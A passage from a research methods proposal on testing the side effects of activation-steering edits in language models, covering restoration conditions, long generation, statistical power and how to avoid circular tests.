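Full restoration isn't automatically safer. In the last row, an ability that depends on x − y returns to normal, but one that depends on y alone moves further from its unedited value, by 0.75 instead of 0.5. The experiment should therefore compare:

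- *None:* the editor leaves the shift as it is.
- *Some:* the editor removes the changes that the listed abilities depend on, while keeping the target effect.
- *All:* the editor removes everything except the part along J'v.
- *Random:* the editor restores as many random directions as in the second condition, while keeping the target effect.

The researcher should adjust the original edit in each condition until the target effects match. If later layers correct part of the shift, as Finlayson and colleagues suggest, the baseline in which the researcher restores no dimensions will still include some correction.

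The account predicts that restoring only some dimensions protects the listed abilities as well as restoring every dimension does. It would count against the account if restoring every dimension kept the target effect and also did the least harm to abilities not on the list, because an editor could then ignore the list.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, held about 90% of a model's later connections at their unedited values and kept about 85% of the steering effect. This suggests that much of what an edit changes downstream is unnecessary for the target, though they did not study side effects.

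Shih and colleagues trained models to write down a changing state step by step, then edited the activation that held the current state. When the edit covered 16 chosen directions, the model's next step followed the edited state in 80% of cases on one task and 91% on another. As useful controls, they also edited 16 random directions and 16 directions outside the chosen ones, and these edits succeeded about 2% of the time. In the experiment on verbs and translation, replacing an activation at one layer had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it at that layer and all later ones. Restoring a single layer may likewise have little effect, because later layers can reintroduce the shift from edited earlier tokens.

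### Long generation (partly done)

A small deviation might be harmless in one sentence but serious after thousands of tokens. Similarly, drift along the thin line used by van Beers and colleagues mattered only near the line's ends.

A model computes each token's activation afresh, so deviations don't simply add up from token to token. They can still persist, because later tokens attend to the keys and values stored for edited tokens, and because the text the model wrote while steered becomes part of its input. To separate these two effects, a researcher can run the unedited model on text the edited model wrote, and the edited model on ordinary text. Turning the edit off halfway through an answer would show whether the model recovers.

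The account predicts that deviations in output-null directions can spread without a growing loss of quality, while deviations that are harmful under M should do more damage the longer they go uncorrected. If edits that are harmless under M caused growing harm, that would be evidence against the account, or at least against an M that covers only the next token.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tests part of this with an edit that stops a reasoning model from repeatedly checking its work. The edit adds a vector equal in length to the activation, but only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer. In unsteered answers, 41.8% of the sixth to tenth paragraphs began with an expression of doubt such as "Wait", as did 46.8% of the 31st to 50th. With steering, the shares were 0.4% and zero. A random vector of the same length left the shares close to their unsteered levels. The effect therefore did not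 fade over the course of an answer, although steered answers are shorter and fewer of them reach a 50th paragraph.

Vitenko also ran 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model with and without the edits. The probabilities of tokens right after an edit changed greatly. The edits could affect the other tokens only through stored keys and values. The typical change in probability for these tokens was zero, and 99.1% stayed within 20% of their unedited probability.

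This is reassuring about occasional edits, but it doesn't cover harm that spreads through the text, because the text was the same in both runs. Vitenko also cites work in which editing every token made a model incoherent after a few turns of conversation. The steering had side effects too. It lowered accuracy on competition problems by 3 to 7 points and made the smallest model switch into Chinese in 37% of its answers to hard problems.

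Longer answers also give a model more chances to make mistakes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that strong steering for compassion with one method lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. Researchers should therefore compare error rates at the same position in the text. That paper's other measures of output quality cover only the first 50 tokens, which is too few to detect gradual damage. At least one measure should come from grading a piece of writing, since other scores can miss the loss of coherence that *Steering at the Source* describes.

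### How many questions it takes

Suppose steering lowers a model's accuracy from 70% to 67%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, with separate questions for the steered and unsteered models, each condition needs

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33)/0.03² ≈ 3,760 questions

The 1.96 sets the significance level, and the 0.842 sets the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket is the sum of the two variances.

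Much of that variance comes from some questions being harder than others. If both models answer the same questions, this source of noise cancels out, and only the questions on which one model is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. Let c be the share of such questions. The number needed is then

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (c − 0.03²)/0.03²

| Share of questions on which the models differ | Questions needed |
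|---|---|
| 5% | 430 |
| 9% | 780 |
| 20% | 1,740 |
| 43% (answers unrelated) | 3,760 |

With 9%, for example, steering breaks 6% of the answers and fixes 3%. The last row shows that pairing doesn't help if the two models' answers are unrelated.

A plain average over 100 questions can't settle the matter. If the two conditions use separate questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 13 points, and the chance of detecting a 3-point drop is about 7%. Even if both conditions use the same questions and their answers differ on 9% of them, the margin is about 6 points and the chance is 17%. Nguyen and colleagues used 100 questions per benchmark to compare COAST with Slerp, so they could easily have missed a real difference of a few points on any one benchmark. Srivastav used only 200 science questions to test how language steering affects ability.

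Vitenko's results show how unstable such scores are. On 200 questions, the same edit with four different starting points appeared to change accuracy by −4.0 to +2.5 points, and all four intervals included zero. Generating several answers per question also reduces noise, but it can't make up for a narrow set of questions.

It is better to decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable and check whether the data rule out a larger one, because failing to detect a drop isn't evidence that there was none. Vitenko set this limit at 2 points. At half strength, the edit lowered accuracy on 400 math problems by 1.62 points, with an interval from 0.31 to 3.00. The average loss is within the limit, but the interval extends beyond it, so the edit fails the test.

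Testing many behaviors creates the opposite problem. With 52 steering vectors and 66 other behaviors, there are 3,432 possible side effects, and testing each at the 5% level would flag about 170 even if none existed. Ong and colleagues corrected for this and also calculated the smallest effect they could detect, 0.10 to 0.12 points on their four-point scale. Results from all five designs should include the smallest detectable effect, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a null result means no harm or too little data.

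### Avoiding circular tests

If a researcher calls a direction relevant because editing it harmed the model, it is no discovery that editing relevant directions harms the model.

In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) edited single dimensions of one attention head and measured accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 70.52% without steering, 73.70% with a method that edits whole blocks, and 74.53% with edits to the best single dimension. Combining four good dimensions raised accuracy further.

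But they seem to have chosen the good dimensions by the same scores. They tried 32 dimensions of this head. If none had any real effect and each score had a random error of 1 point, the best of the 32 would look about 2 points better than the unsteered model. This criticism applies only to the demonstration, because their actual method chooses dimensions differently.

Wang and colleagues' experiment is partly circular. They prove that among small edits, the weighted edit changes the output least, so the experiment mainly tests whether this advantage holds for larger edits. COAST avoids this circularity because its matrix comes from activations alone, but edit strength could still explain why its damage score correlates with accuracy.

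Ong and colleagues set a better example for these experiments because they tested their forecasts on behaviors whose side effects were not used to build the forecasting method. For new steering vectors, the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 when predicting from the similarity between steering vectors. Repeating the measurement gave correlations of 0.83 to 0.91, so the forecasts captured a real but modest part of what could be predicted.

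Holding out one behavior at a time is still too lenient a test of M, because a single pattern accounts for most of the side effects. A matrix fitted to "explains in depth" will probably predict "gives long answers". Researchers should hold out whole groups of behaviors, for example by estimating M on coding and tutoring, then testing it against measured harm to emotional support and safety.

A strict separation makes failure ambiguous, though. If M doesn't predict harm to emotional support, the theory could be wrong, or the list of abilities used to estimate M could be too short. The test should therefore have two stages, with M fixed before either begins. The first checks whether M predicts harm to the listed abilities on new prompts. If it doesn't, the quadratic measure has failed. The second checks whether M also predicts harm to unlisted abilities, which matters to an editor who can't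 list every ability.

### What each outcome would imply

| Experiment | Result | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Matched edits | The edit with lower u'Mu does less harm, even to abilities outside the list | Sensitivity predicts side effects better than length does |
| Matched edits | It does less harm to listed abilities only | The theory works, but an edit is only as safe as the list is complete |
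| Matched edits | Both edits do equal harm | M is a poor measure of harm, and the shortest edit is a sensible default |
| Variance split | Layers shrink deviations that would change the answer and leave the rest | The model behaves somewhat like a minimal intervention controller |
| Variance split | Layers shrink both kinds equally | The model filters noise without regard to the task |
| Null component | The coupled edit does the least harm | Editors should move null directions along with the target |
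| Null component | The shortest edit does the least harm | Editors can leave null directions untouched |
| Restoration | Restoring some dimensions protects listed abilities as well as restoring all | Editors should correct only what the listed abilities depend on |
| Restoration | Restoring all keeps the target effect and best protects unlisted abilities | Editors should restore everything except the target direction, with or without a list |
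| Long generation | Null deviations spread, but harm per token stays level | Editors can leave these deviations uncorrected in long answers |
| Long generation | Harm grows even when M predicts none | M has to cover the rest of the answer as well as the next token |
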